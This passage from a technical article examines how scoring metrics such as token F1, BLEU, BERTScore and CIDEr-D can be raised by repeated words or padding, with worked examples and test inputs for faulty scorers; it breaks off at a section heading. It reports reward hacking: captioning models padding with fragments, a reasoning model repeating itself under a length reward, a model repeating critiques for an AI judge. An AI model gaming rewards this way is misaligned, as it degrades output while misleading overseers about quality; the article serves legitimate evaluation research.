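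The counting rule can change whether a response passes. By default, *F1Evaluator.cs*, which wraps the algorithm, passes a response that scores 0.5 or more. The dog sentence passes if "on the mat" appears once or twice and fails if it appears three or more times. If the algorithm used one-sided counting instead, every version would pass.

Microsoft tests its BLEU code in a similar way. *BLEUAlgorithmTests.cs* requires a precision of 2/7 (0.2857) for the seven copies of "the" with two references, and 17/18 (0.9444) for the guide sentence with all three of its references. The tests therefore cover both the clipping and the limits pooled across references.

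ROUGE packages vary more. For single words, the F-score version of ROUGE is the same calculation as token-overlap F1. MMEval, a library of evaluation code, implements the formula from the proof in Python, counting hits by adding up the smaller of each word's two counts. Zhao and colleagues give the same formula in their appendix, so a reader can reproduce their overlap count without looking at any code.

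Grusky's comparison of ROUGE packages shows that such agreement can't be taken for granted. Grusky scored about 13,000 summaries with each package and compared each result with the original ROUGE program's. Without word stemming, Google's package matched the original on every single-word score. The Python package installed as "rouge" differed on 98% of them, though its GitHub description warns only that results may differ slightly from the official program. Scores from these two packages therefore aren't interchangeable, although the count of mismatches doesn't show how large the differences were or what caused them.

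ROUGE-L, which looks for the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, needs an extra guard when it scores summaries of several sentences. Google Research's *rouge-score 0.1.2* compares every reference sentence with every candidate sentence and combines the matches for each reference sentence in a union. The union counts each word in that reference sentence once, even if several candidate sentences contain it, but a candidate word can still match in more than one reference sentence.

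If the reference is "The cat slept. The dog slept." and the candidate is "The bird slept.", the candidate's "the" and "slept" each match in both reference sentences. That gives four matches for a three-word candidate, and a precision of 4/3. To prevent this, a program has to apply one-to-one matching across sentence boundaries, keeping a running tally for both texts and crossing off a word on each side whenever it credits a match.

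### Inputs that expose a faulty scorer

You can tell which counting rule a scorer uses by testing it on a few short inputs that repeat a content word. Repeating "the" wouldn't work if the scorer follows SQuAD, because such a scorer deletes that word, so seven copies would score 0 under every rule.

The inputs below use the reference "green tea black tea", which repeats a word and contains no articles or punctuation.

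| Candidate | One-to-one (correct) | One-sided counting | Two-sided checking | Pair counting | Distinct words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "green tea black tea" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| "tea" six times | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.67 | 2.40 | 0.50 |
| "green tea black" | 0.86 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.00 |
| "white", then "tea" twice | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 1.14 | 0.40 |
| "white", then "tea" six times | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.63 | 2.18 | 0.40 |

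If there is time for only one test, it should be "tea" six times, because each of the five rules gives it a different score. The identical text detects only pair counting. The last two rows are useful together because they show the effect of adding four copies of "tea". The score should fall from 0.57 to 0.36, but it rises under two-sided checking and stays the same when a scorer compares sets.

Some checks don't require working out a score in advance:

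- Add a copy of a word that the candidate already uses as often as the reference. The score must fall, unless it was 0.
- Swap the candidate and the reference. F1 must stay the same, because 2M/(m + k) treats the two texts alike. One-sided counting fails this: it gives "tea" six times 1.20 as the candidate and 0.40 as the reference.
- Try many random pairs of texts made from three or four different words, so that repeats are common. No score may exceed 1.

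Scorers that accept several references need their own test. Suppose the references are "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do". If the scorer keeps the best score against any single reference, "I I I" should score 0.33 and "I always invariably perpetually do" should score 0.75. A score of 1 for "I I I" means the program has joined the references.

Empty texts are also worth testing, because even correct scorers handle them differently. When both texts are empty, the SQuAD 1.1 script returns 0, whereas GitHub's *squad utils* returns 1. Microsoft's evaluator reports an error instead of a score when the response is empty. Any of these can be reasonable, but only the first two work for a training program that requires a number for every answer.

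## What changes when words are matched by meaning?

Under exact matching, a surplus copy of a word has nothing left to match and counts as wrong. If a scorer gives credit for similar words, the surplus copy can get partial credit for matching an unrelated word, because almost any two words are similar to some degree. Some scorers that match by meaning also drop the one-to-one rule, so the copy gets full credit.

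Researchers match by meaning because exact matching misses paraphrases. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the reference "people like foreign cars". The candidate "consumers prefer imported cars" means nearly the same thing but shares only "cars", so its token-overlap F1 is 0.25. "People like visiting places abroad" has a different meaning but scores higher, at 0.44, because it shares two words.

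### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An *embedding* represents a token as a list of numbers, or vector. A neural network learns these numbers from large amounts of text, and words used in similar ways tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. *Cosine similarity* measures how similar the directions of two vectors are. For vectors x and y, it is x·y / (|x||y|), where x·y is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries and |x| and |y| are their lengths. It is 1 when the directions are the same, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite.

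BERTScore takes its embeddings from the language model BERT or one of its successors. These embeddings are *contextual*, meaning that a word's vector depends on the words around it. For example, "bank" has a different vector beside "river" than beside "loan".

### Greedy alignment

To compute precision, BERTScore finds the most similar reference token for each candidate token and averages those similarities. Recall works the same way in the other direction:

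**Precision = (1/m) × the sum, over candidate tokens, of the highest similarity to any reference token**

**Recall = (1/k) × the sum, over reference tokens, of the highest similarity to any candidate token**

F1 is their harmonic mean, as before. The matching method is called *greedy alignment*. The program finds each token's best match separately, without tracking which matches it has already used, so ten copies of a word can all match the same reference token.

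If identical words have a similarity of 1 and all other pairs have 0, the two formulas become two-sided checking, one of the faulty counting rules for exact words. Zhang and colleagues define exact matching the same way. They list BLEU's rule that a reference n-gram can match only once as a modification of this definition, and BERTScore generalises the definition without that rule.

As a toy example, suppose the reference is "cat sat" and each word has the same vector wherever it appears, so identical words have a similarity of 1. The other similarities are invented: 0.4 between "cat" and "sat", 0.6 between "slept" and "sat", and 0.3 between "slept" and "cat". A sensible scorer should rate "cat slept" above "cat cat".

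Greedy alignment gives "cat cat" a higher F1 than "cat slept". Both copies of "cat" match the reference's "cat" perfectly, so precision is 1. For recall, the reference's "cat" gets 1 and "sat" gets 0.4, which averages 0.7, so F1 is 0.82. For "cat slept", precision and recall are both (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8, so F1 is 0.80.

A single "cat" also scores 0.82, so the second copy does not raise the score. As in two-sided checking, repetition raises the score only when it dilutes a weaker match. For example, adding another "cat" to "cat slept" raises F1 from 0.80 to 0.83, and further copies move it towards 0.89.

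The effect is harder to predict with real contextual embeddings. The second "cat" has different neighbours from the first and therefore a different vector, and its presence also shifts the vectors of the other words. The toy example shows that nothing in the formula prevents repetition from raising the score, but not how much a repeated word would raise BERTScore in practice.

### The assignment problem

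To restore the one-to-one rule, the program has to choose which words to pair. Clipping can't do this because it works only if different words never match the same token, and here "slept" and a second "cat" could both match "sat".

Turian and colleagues' grid for exact words still works if each cell holds a similarity score instead of marking an exact match. The program then solves the *assignment problem*: it chooses the cells with the largest total, taking at most one from any row or column. Taking the most similar pair first and working down can miss the best total, because that pair may use up the only good match for another word. The Hungarian algorithm always finds the best total and is fast enough to run during training.

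If S is the total similarity of the chosen pairs, precision is S/m, recall is S/k, and

**F1 = 2S / (m + k)**

This is the formula for exact words with S in place of the overlap count. For "cat cat", one copy matches "cat" and the other must match "sat", so S is 1.4 and F1 is 0.70. For "cat slept", S is 1.6 and F1 is 0.80, so it now ranks above "cat cat", as it should.

Jin and Gildea (2022), in *Rewarding Semantic Similarity under Optimized Alignments for AMR-to-Text Generation*, use this score as a training reward. They write the problem as minimising total distance, where distance is 1 minus similarity, and require only that no token has more than one match. As written, this allows a matching with no pairs, which has a total distance of zero. Standard solvers avoid this by pairing every token of the shorter text, however poor the match.

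### Optimal transport

Another approach lets a token split its match among several counterparts. Each token gets a weight, and the weights in each text add up to 1. The program moves weight from the candidate's tokens to the reference's, choosing the moves that minimize the total of weight moved times the distance between the two words. The weight leaving each candidate token and the weight reaching each reference token must equal that token's own weight. Mathematicians call this *optimal transport*, and the minimum total is the earth mover's distance.

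*MoverScore* (Zhao, Peyrard and colleagues, 2019) scores texts by this distance and gives rarer words more weight. It describes BERTScore's alignment as "one-to-one", which can be confusing. The term here means that each word is matched to a single counterpart, but several words can still share the same one.

Jin and Gildea also test a transport score, which they call continuous. They weight each token by the length of its vector and use the resulting flows to average similarities. Every token then counts equally in precision and recall, which they combine into an F1.

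The table compares the rules on the toy case. Transport uses equal weights within each text. In the last column, similarities below 0.5 are set to zero before the one-to-one matching.

| Candidate | Greedy | Transport | One-to-one | One-to-one, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| "cat cat" | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| "cat cat cat" | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
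| "cat slept" | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| "cat slept cat" | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| "cat sat" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "cat sat cat sat" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Transport also ranks "cat slept" above "cat cat", because the reference's "cat" can receive only half of the total weight. But it limits only each word's share of the text, so one, two or three copies of "cat" all score 0.70, since "cat" makes up the whole candidate each time. Repeating a whole text doesn't change these shares, so "cat sat cat sat" gets a perfect score. A model that repeats its entire answer in a loop would not lower its score, at least when repeated words keep the same vectors.

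### Partial credit for surplus copies

In the one-to-one column, repetition raises the score slightly, from 0.67 for "cat" to 0.70 for "cat cat". The program pairs the second "cat" with "sat" and credits 0.4, even though the two words are a poor match. A third copy lowers the score because the reference has no unmatched tokens left.

Suppose an extra token raises the total similarity by s. F1 changes from 2S/(m + k) to 2(S + s)/(m + k + 1), so it rises exactly when s is greater than S/(m + k), which is half the current F1. When only exact words match, a surplus copy has an s of 0 and can't raise F1. When words are matched by similarity, a surplus copy raises F1 if its match with a leftover word adds more than half the current F1. Adding more than 0.5 is always enough, because F1 can't exceed 1.

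Real similarities may often pass that 0.5 mark. Zhang and colleagues found that BERTScore values fall in a narrow range, so they offer a rescaled version. They average the score over a million pairs of random sentences to get a baseline b, then replace each score R with (R − b)/(1 − b). One translation system they tested has a raw F1 of 0.943 and a rescaled F1 of 0.664 on English text, which implies a baseline of about 0.83. The best matches between two unrelated English sentences therefore average roughly 0.83. A leftover match would be worse than a best match, but probably still above 0.5. With raw similarities like these, a one-to-one score would rise with almost any padding until the candidate was as long as the reference.

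Rescaling the final BERTScore doesn't affect this, since it leaves the ranking of texts unchanged. Rescaling each pair's similarity before summing would help, because a match between unrelated words would then add about zero to the total.

A cruder method is to give no credit for similarities below a threshold. With a cut-off of 0.5, the second "cat" gets no credit and the score for "cat cat" falls from 0.67 to 0.50, while "slept" keeps its 0.6. A cut-off of 0.35 would let the second "cat" keep its credit, and a cut-off of 0.7 would also remove the credit for "slept", lowering "cat slept" to 0.50, the same score as "cat cat". The invented numbers leave a gap between 0.4 and 0.6, but real embeddings may not separate near-synonyms from loosely related words so cleanly. A threshold also removes some of the partial credit that made matching by meaning attractive for training.

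The score can also depend on whether weak pairs are removed before or after matching. Suppose two candidate words could pair with two reference words at similarities of 1.0 and 0.3, or the other way round at 0.6 and 0.6. If matching comes first, the program chooses the first pairing because its total is higher, 1.3 against 1.2. A threshold of 0.5 then removes the 0.3 pair and leaves 1.0. The program would have chosen the second pairing, and kept its total of 1.2, if it had applied the threshold before matching.

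*STAR-OPD* (2026), a paper on extracting opinions from reviews, applies its threshold after the matching. Each extracted item includes a target, an aspect, a sentiment and the words that express the opinion. The scorer uses the Hungarian algorithm to pair predicted items with correct ones, comparing only the first three parts. It leaves out the opinion words because a phrase might start or end a word too early, which could make the pairs unstable. In the strictest score, a pair counts only if the opinion words also overlap enough. A pair that fails this test scores zero, so a duplicate item forced into a pair gets no partial credit.

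A scorer can also give credit to tokens left unmatched. *SDR* (Gulluk, Van Puyvelde and colleagues, 2026) compares whole sentences in chest X-ray reports, using one embedding per sentence. One of its distances uses one-to-one matching but penalizes each leftover sentence only by its distance to the nearest sentence in the other report. If the reference has two sentences and the generated report contains both but repeats one, the repeat is at distance zero from its counterpart, so the report still gets a perfect score.

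They also define *partial* transport, which moves only a fraction of the total weight and discards the rest without penalty. The same report gets a perfect score under all three fractions they use. (If their *sets* of embeddings are taken literally, exact duplicates would be merged, but a reworded repeat would remain.) Both relaxations are reasonable because a good report can contain more sentences than its reference, but neither can distinguish an extra finding from a repeated one by counting.

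### A one-to-one reward in training

Jin and Gildea tested whether the alignment rule matters when a model is trained on the score. Their model turned *meaning graphs* into sentences. The graphs use Abstract Meaning Representation, in which nodes and arrows record who did what to whom without fixing the wording. Many sentences can express the same graph, so a reward based on meaning should suit the task better than one based on exact words.

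They started from a small, 60-million-parameter version of the language model T5. The dataset had about 36,000 pairs of graphs and sentences for training, and about 1,400 each for development and testing. They trained one model only with *cross-entropy*, which teaches a model to predict each next word of the reference. For the other four, they combined cross-entropy, weighted 0.7, with a reinforcement-learning term, weighted 0.3.

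For that term, the model produces one sentence by random sampling and another by always choosing the most probable next word. Training makes the sampled sentence more likely only if it gets the higher reward. The four rewards were BLEU, BERTScore-style greedy F1, F1 from optimal transport, and one-to-one F1.

Besides BLEU and METEOR, the table gives test results for chrF, which compares character sequences, and BLEURT, a neural model trained on human ratings.

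| Reward | BLEU | METEOR | chrF | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (cross-entropy only) | 36.37 | 39.94 | 65.68 | 56.30 |
| BLEU | 37.06 | 40.30 | 66.19 | 56.08 |
| Greedy F1 | 36.06 | 39.85 | 65.23 | 55.45 |
| Transport F1 | 36.91 | 40.34 | 66.07 | 55.96 |
| One-to-one F1 | 37.65 | 40.61 | 66.55 | 57.01 |

The one-to-one reward scored highest on every metric, including BLEU, where it beat the BLEU reward. The greedy reward scored lowest on every metric, below the model with no reward. On BLEURT, only the one-to-one reward improved on cross-entropy. The cross-entropy model began to overfit at epoch 18, but the one-to-one model kept improving on the development set well after that.

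Jin and Gildea suggest that greedy alignment did badly because it gives excess credit for repeated words, and that BLEU's clipping may explain why the BLEU reward beat the greedy one. The results fit this explanation, but Jin and Gildea didn't count repetitions in any model's output. Their evidence is one example about bacteria, in which the greedy model's sentence contains "bacterium" twice and "bacteriums" once. The one-to-one model's sentence also contains "bacterium" twice, and the reference mentions "bacteria" twice. The greedy model's only extra mention is therefore "bacteriums", which the model trained without any reward also produced.

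Other explanations fit the scores about as well. One-to-one F1 lowers the reward for any candidate longer than its reference, whether or not the extra words are repeats, so the gain could come from better control of length or from more accurate pairing of words that occur only once. There is also only one score per reward, and without repeated runs we can't tell how much of the 1.6-point difference in BLEU is chance. The experiment is good evidence that the alignment rule can affect training, but only weak evidence that repetition is the reason.

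Earlier work doesn't establish the cause. Jin and Gildea mention a 2019 summarisation system that became less repetitive after training on greedy BERTScore. They suggest that BERT's embeddings may have suited the system's news articles unusually well.

### Why evaluation studies find little difference

In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues compared how well greedy alignment and optimal transport agreed with human ratings of translations into English. Optimal transport brought no consistent improvement. Averaged over the seven source languages, the correlation with human ratings was 0.717 for greedy F1 and 0.698 for transport. With *MoverScore*'s other refinements added to both, the correlations were 0.739 and 0.737.

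Zhao and colleagues, the rival team, found much the same. When they compared transport with greedy F1 on four languages, using the same embeddings, the correlations never differed by more than 0.005. They conjecture that contextual embeddings soften greedy alignment because each word's vector contains information about the whole sentence.

Chen, Belouadi and Eger (2022), in *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics*, reran BERTScore, *MoverScore* and BaryScore, another metric that uses transport. On one set of translations, the metrics' average rank correlations with human judgment were 0.354, 0.350 and 0.339, respectively. Chen and colleagues doubt that the more complicated alignments have a critical effect, and found that how a program prepares the text can matter more for languages with many word endings.

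These findings are compatible with Jin and Gildea's. The evaluation studies used translations produced by 2018, before BERTScore existed, so the systems could not have been trained to raise it. Two scoring rules can give similar results on those translations and still score "cat cat" differently. A translation system would rarely write "cat cat", but training it to raise the score can make such repetition common.

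The studies also compared different methods. Zhang and colleagues compared greedy alignment with transport, which, unlike one-to-one matching, can split a word's match among several words. In Jin and Gildea's results, transport did better than greedy alignment but worse than one-to-one matching, so a null result for transport is weak evidence about one-to-one matching.

Jin and Gildea also used different embeddings, taking theirs from the lowest level of T5 to save memory. Vectors at that level presumably don't yet depend on context, so every copy of a word has the same vector, as in the toy case. If Zhao and colleagues are right that context softens greedy alignment, this choice removed the softening and made the flaw as large as possible. One could separate the two explanations by training the same model with BERT's contextual embeddings under both rules and counting repeated words in the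 output.

In more recent work on selection, Gulluk and colleagues sampled five X-ray reports per image and kept the one closest to a collection of real reports. Averaged over four commercial language models, the reports selected by greedy and one-to-one distance both had a BERTScore F1 of 0.241, compared with 0.212 for reports chosen at random. On a clinical measure, the two methods scored 0.676 and 0.678. With only five ordinary samples per image, there may have been little repetition for either method to reward or penalise.

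Gulluk and colleagues' training results show that a greedy reward doesn't always do harm. On one of two datasets, greedy matching of sentences gave the best average on all four main metrics for the findings section of the reports, ahead of supervised training and an exact-match reward. This may be partly because a model has fewer chances to repeat a whole sentence than a single word. The training comparison covers only the two distances they call most useful, the greedy one and a stricter one that looks only at the worst-matched sentence, so it doesn't show how a one-to-one reward would have done.

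Greedy alignment is still used as a training signal. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) rewards a model partly for the BERTScore F1 of its replies. The "clip" in its formula only keeps the final score between 0 and 1 and doesn't limit how often a word can match. Using a language model to judge similarity doesn't remove the problem either. After its model learned to repeat identical critiques, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* had to tell the judge to check for repeated arguments first.

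Matching words more accurately doesn't fix a similarity score that fails to measure content. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) trained a model to reconstruct a text from another model's internal state, using pairs of better and worse attempts. Training on pairs ranked by BERTScore alone hardly changed BERTScore F1, and the reconstructions preserved slightly less of the text's gist and detail. Training on pairs ranked by a language model for gist or detail substantially improved both but lowered BERTScore F1.

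## Why can a length penalty bring repetition back?

With one-to-one matching, each surplus copy of a word lowers F1. Other scores penalize candidates that are too short, and a surplus copy can still raise those scores by making the candidate longer.

### BLEU's brevity penalty

BLEU needs a length term because it measures precision without recall. Papineni and colleagues show the problem with the candidate "of the", scored against three full-length references. Its precision is perfect, at 2/2 for single words and 1/1 for pairs. They therefore multiply precision by a *brevity penalty*, which depends on the candidate's length m and the reference's length k:

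**Brevity penalty = 1 if m > k, and e^(1 − k/m) if m ≤ k**

A candidate half as long as the reference keeps e^(−1), or 37%, of its score. Candidates longer than the reference get no penalty, since surplus words already lower their precision.

The effect on repetition is easiest to see if BLEU counts only single words. Suppose the reference has ten different words and the candidate consists of three of them. Precision is 3/3 and the brevity penalty is e^(1 − 10/3), so the score is about 0.10. If the candidate then repeats its three words until it is ten words long, clipping still limits the matches to three, and precision drops to 3/10. But the brevity penalty rises to 1, so the score roughly triples to 0.30.

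| Candidate length | BLEU, single words | The same without clipping | One-to-one F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (no padding) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| 15 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.24 |

Without clipping, the padded candidate would get a perfect score. But clipping only limits the gain from repetition, whereas F1 falls with every repeat.

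### Why padding pays up to the reference length

When a candidate of m words has M matches and is no longer than the k-word reference, its score is the precision, M/m, times the brevity penalty, e^(1 − k/m). An extra word that adds no match lowers the precision but raises the value of the brevity penalty. With a ten-word reference, going from three words to four multiplies the precision by 0.75 and the brevity penalty by 2.30, so the score rises by 73%.

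The logarithm of the score is ln M − ln m + 1 − k/m, and its derivative with respect to m is (k − m)/m². This is positive while the candidate is shorter than the reference and zero when the lengths are equal, so every surplus word up to that length raises the score. After that, the brevity penalty stays at 1 and precision keeps falling, so the score falls too. M does not appear in the derivative, so the result holds for any candidate with at least one match.

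At its peak the score equals M/k, which is recall. However, a candidate can raise recall only by matching another reference word, while any added word helps it avoid the brevity penalty. The padding doesn't have to be repetition, and a new word would be a better choice because it might match something, but a model that has no good guesses left can still add length by repeating earlier words.

Multiplying one-to-one F1 by a brevity penalty causes the same problem. In the ten-word example, the three-word candidate then scores 0.045 and the padded one scores 0.30, so padding raises the score even more than it does under BLEU.

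Matching longer phrases reduces the gain from padding but doesn't remove it. Suppose the three matching words are consecutive in the reference, and the score combines the precisions for phrases of one, two and three words with a geometric mean, as BLEU does. The short candidate still scores 0.10, while the padded one scores about 0.20, assuming the repeats create no new matches.

Papineni and colleagues compute the brevity penalty over a whole test set, because computing it for each sentence would harshly penalize small length deviations in short sentences. With a whole-set penalty, a system could make up for one short translation by padding another. In reinforcement learning, the reward usually has to score each text separately, so the penalty is again harsh on small deviations in short texts.

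### From CIDEr to CIDEr-D

The best-documented case of a length penalty interacting with repetition is in image captioning. *CIDEr* (Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh, 2014) proposed scoring a generated caption by comparing it with captions written by people. The score weights each phrase of one to four words more heavily if few other images have captions containing it, so "giraffe" counts for much more than "a". Each caption becomes a vector of these weights, each multiplied by how often its phrase occurs in the caption. The score is the average cosine similarity between the generated caption's vector and the vectors of the human-written captions.

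Because cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, repeating correct words can reduce the effect of a wrong one, as it does under two-sided checking. When we count single words with equal weights, the candidate "giraffe eats carrots" has a similarity of 0.67 to the reference "giraffe eats leaves". If "giraffe eats" appears five times before "carrots", the similarity rises to 0.81.

Vedantam and colleagues noticed that the score could rise when a caption repeated words the model was confident about. They made a version called CIDEr-D that is harder to game. Besides no longer treating different forms of a word as identical, it multiplies the similarity by a Gaussian penalty on the difference in length. They then saw that a caption could game this penalty too, by repeating confident words until it reached the right length, so they added clipping. For one reference and phrases of one length,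 the result is:

**CIDEr-D = 10 × e^(−(m − k)² / 2σ²) × min(c, r)·r / (|c||r|)**

Here c and r are the candidate's and the reference's vectors, min takes the smaller of each pair of entries, and σ is 6. The final score averages this value over references and phrase lengths from one to four words. On ordinary sentences, it gives nearly the same ranking as CIDEr, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

In the giraffe example, clipping the counts reduces the similarity of the repetitive caption from 0.81 to 0.16. (The published formula is looser than the description that goes with it. Its vectors hold each phrase's share of the caption instead of its count, and clipping the shares would leave 0.59.)

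Even with clipping, a short caption can score higher by repeating words to match its reference's length. A caption 12 words shorter than its reference has a length factor of e^(−144/72), or about 0.14, so reaching the full length multiplies this factor by 7.4. The repetition also lowers the similarity, because it lengthens the candidate vector in the denominator, but this effect can be much smaller. Suppose a caption has 26 different words of equal weight and its reference has 38 words. Saying 12 of the caption's words a second time multiplies the single-word similarity by 0.65, so the score still rises almost fivefold. Repeating common words such as "a" would lower the similarity even less, because they have very little weight.

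### Unfinished sentences as padding

Training captioning models on CIDEr-D soon showed that they could exploit the metric despite its length penalty and clipping. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (2016) introduced the kind of training that Jin and Gildea later used, in which a sampled text must score higher than the model's usual output. At first, most of the gains came from fragments such as "with a" and "and a", which add length and match phrases that occur in many references.

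Counting the end-of-sentence marker as a word fixed the problem, because a caption that breaks off after "with a" then fails to match the reference phrases that include the marker.

Not everyone adopted the fix. Hu, Cavicchioli and Capotondi (2023), in *A request for clarity over the End of Sequence token*, inspected the code of 25 captioning systems. Twelve included the end-of-sequence marker, eight left it out, and five had no code available. They also trained the same model with and without the marker from four random starting points. The average CIDEr-D score on the test set was 128.9 with the marker and 130.9 without it, but about half of the captions generated without it ended in a fragment. Deleting those fragments lowered the 130.9 to 127.3.

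Those two extra points exceed the 1.8-point gap between the leading systems of 2019 and 2020, so the flaw was big enough to change a ranking. Deleting a fragment removes both its length and its matches, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed.

### Long captions in Portuguese

The Gaussian penalty does little harm when references are short and similar in length. In MS COCO, the standard English captioning dataset, captions average 10.5 words with a standard deviation of 2.2. A caption two words shorter than its reference keeps 95% of its score, so padding it would gain little.

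#PraCegoVer is a dataset of Instagram images with Portuguese descriptions for people with visual impairments. In the subset of about 63,000 images that dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (2021), in *CIDEr-R*, used for training, descriptions average 37.8 words with a standard deviation of 26.8. Each image has one reference, where MS COCO has several. A caption of average length, compared with a reference one standard deviation longer, has a length factor of about 0.00005.

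The models trained on CIDEr-D repeated words until their captions were about as long as the references. One 23-word reference describes an aerial photo of a toll plaza and a bridge. The generated caption has 20 words, including "aérea" (aerial) three times, "casas" (houses) six times and "mostrando" (showing) twice. Without the eight surplus copies, it would have 12 words, and its length factor would fall from 0.88 to 0.19. If all words had equal weight, the repeats would slightly more than double the single-word part of the score, even with clipping.

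Dos Santos and colleagues show the problem more clearly with a caption they wrote by hand. The reference describes a bird on a cow's back, with a dog and another bird nearby. Under CIDEr-D, "A cow and a dog on a street" scores 12.5, while a garbled caption that mentions a cat and repeats "on", "and" and "dog" scores 201.1. The sensible caption is 14 words shorter than the reference, so its length factor is 0.066. Without that factor, it would have scored about 190.

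The evidence that training *caused* the repetition is weaker. dos Santos and colleagues give examples but no counts, and they don't show what the models wrote before training on CIDEr-D. Models can repeat themselves heavily before they receive any reward. In *Training for Diversity in Image Paragraph Captioning*, Melas-Kyriazi, Han and Rush (2018) counted an average of 25.9 repeated three-word phrases per paragraph from a model trained only to predict the next word, compared with 0.62 in paragraphs written by people.

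Training that model on CIDEr raised its score only from 12.9 to 13.8. Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues then made the model less likely to choose any word that would complete a phrase it had already used, which reduced the repeats to 0.67 per paragraph and raised the score to 22.7. Adding CIDEr training to this raised the score to 30.6, but the repeats went back up to 3.70. That increase is some evidence that the reward favours repetition, though the number of different phrases shared with the reference also rose, from 2.97 to 3.49.

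The Portuguese models probably repeated themselves partly because they couldn't describe the images well. Their CIDEr-D score was 4.7, compared with 120.5 for the same kind of model on MS COCO. A model that describes images well can fill 38 words with correct details, which raises the similarity as well as the length factor.

### What CIDEr-R changed

dos Santos and colleagues replaced the Gaussian penalty with two others. Their length penalty divides the difference in length by the length of the reference:

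**Length penalty = e^(−(m − k)² / k²)**

Their repetition penalty compares how often each word occurs in the two texts. A word that occurs in both gets the factor 1/(1 + d), where d is the difference between its two counts. A word that occurs only in the candidate gets the factor 1/c, where c is its count. The penalty multiplies the factors for all the candidate's distinct words and takes the m-th root, where m is the candidate's length.

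CIDEr-R raises the repetition penalty to the power 0.8 and the length penalty to the power 0.2, then multiplies both by the clipped similarity. These exponents came from a random search. Because the length penalty's exponent is so small, it can lower a short caption's score by at most 18%.

For the caption about houses, the two penalties together come to 0.84 with the eight surplus copies and 0.91 without them. The repeats also lower the clipped similarity, so they no longer raise the score. The repetition penalty is quite mild because the root spreads it over the whole caption. Most of the change comes from weakening the length penalty.

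The captions from models trained on CIDEr-R were shorter and, in the published examples, less repetitive. The scores on the Portuguese data are more mixed. The table gives scores averaged over three training runs, listing the score for models trained on CIDEr-D before the score for those trained on CIDEr-R.

| Score | All lengths | References up to 20 words | References up to 10 words |
|---|---|---|---|
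| CIDEr-R | 10.8 → 12.6 | 10.2 → 16.1 | 8.6 → 9.6 |
| CIDEr-D | 4.7 → 3.3 | 9.5 → 10.9 | 8.8 → 9.3 |
| ROUGE-L | 14.5 → 12.6 | 15.9 → 15.4 | 15.0 → 15.1 |
| METEOR | 7.1 → 5.0 | 7.9 → 6.7 | 6.4 → 6.2 |
| BLEU-4 | 1.6 → 0.7 | 1.8 → 1.7 | 1.0 → 1.1 |

Across the full range of lengths, only CIDEr-R improved, and it was the training target. The best evidence for the new reward comes from references of up to 20 words, where CIDEr-D also rose, even though the competing models had trained on CIDEr-D. For references of up to ten words, the improvement in CIDEr-D is smaller than the variation between runs.

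dos Santos and colleagues set aside ROUGE-L, METEOR and BLEU-4 because these agree poorly with human judgment. That is a fair objection, and shorter captions would lower some of these scores anyway. But CIDEr-D, one of the two scores they do accept, fell by almost a third on the longest captions, which were the ones they most wanted to fix. No human judges rated the Portuguese captions, so it remains unclear whether readers would prefer a short caption that leaves things out to a longer one that repeats itself.

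CIDEr-R doesn't rank the hand-written examples reliably either. "A cow and a dog on a street" scores slightly higher than the garbled caption, at 133.2 to 129.6, but three of the five correct captions for that image still score lower than the garbled one, compared with all five under CIDEr-D.

### Length rewards without word matching

A reward can encourage padding even if it doesn't measure word overlap. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to reason about mathematics before answering. Their reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and how long the reasoning was. Wrong answers received a smaller penalty when the reasoning was longer, to encourage the model to keep thinking about hard problems.

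With enough training, the model began repeating itself to lengthen its reasoning on hard questions. The pressure to repeat was strongest when few answers were correct, which fits the explanation that models pad when they can't do better. Yeo and colleagues added a penalty for repeated phrases, and the model then gave shorter answers and scored higher on tests. The penalty worked best when it applied to the repeated tokens instead of the whole answer.

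A length reward doesn't always bring repetition back. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) rewarded a model for the format and length of its answers, without checking whether they were correct, and tracked the longest repeated passage. Repetition started high, fell within 15 training steps and stayed low. It also started high in a model rewarded for correct answers, mostly because of formatting errors, so the length reward probably didn't cause the drop.

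Penalising repetition directly can lower accuracy, because good reasoning also repeats phrases. *HAPO* (2025), which trains models to reason more briefly, tried a penalty equal to the share of tokens in repeated three-token sequences. Answers became shorter, but accuracy fell by about 5% to 9% on three mathematics tests. *HAPO* suggests that the penalty was too strong and that counting only longer repeated sequences might help.

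Another option is to loosen the length penalty. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) applies no penalty when a response's length is within a range around the reference length. Outside that range, the penalty grows linearly up to a cap, more steeply for short responses than for long ones. Padding can't reduce the penalty for a response already in the range, and the cap limits how much it can reduce the penalty for a shorter one. However, a response just below the range can still avoid the penalty by repeating a few words.

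## Which poor texts still score well?

One-to-one matching stops extra copies of a word from raising the score, but the score is still based on shared words. A text can therefore score well when it has all the reference's words in a meaningless order, or when it differs by a single word that reverses the meaning. *Towards Neural Language Evaluators* (2019) describes both faults in BLEU and ROUGE, and also notes that a good paraphrase can score low. Unless noted otherwise, the worked examples below assume a scorer that correctly matches words one to one and counts articles.

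### Scrambled order

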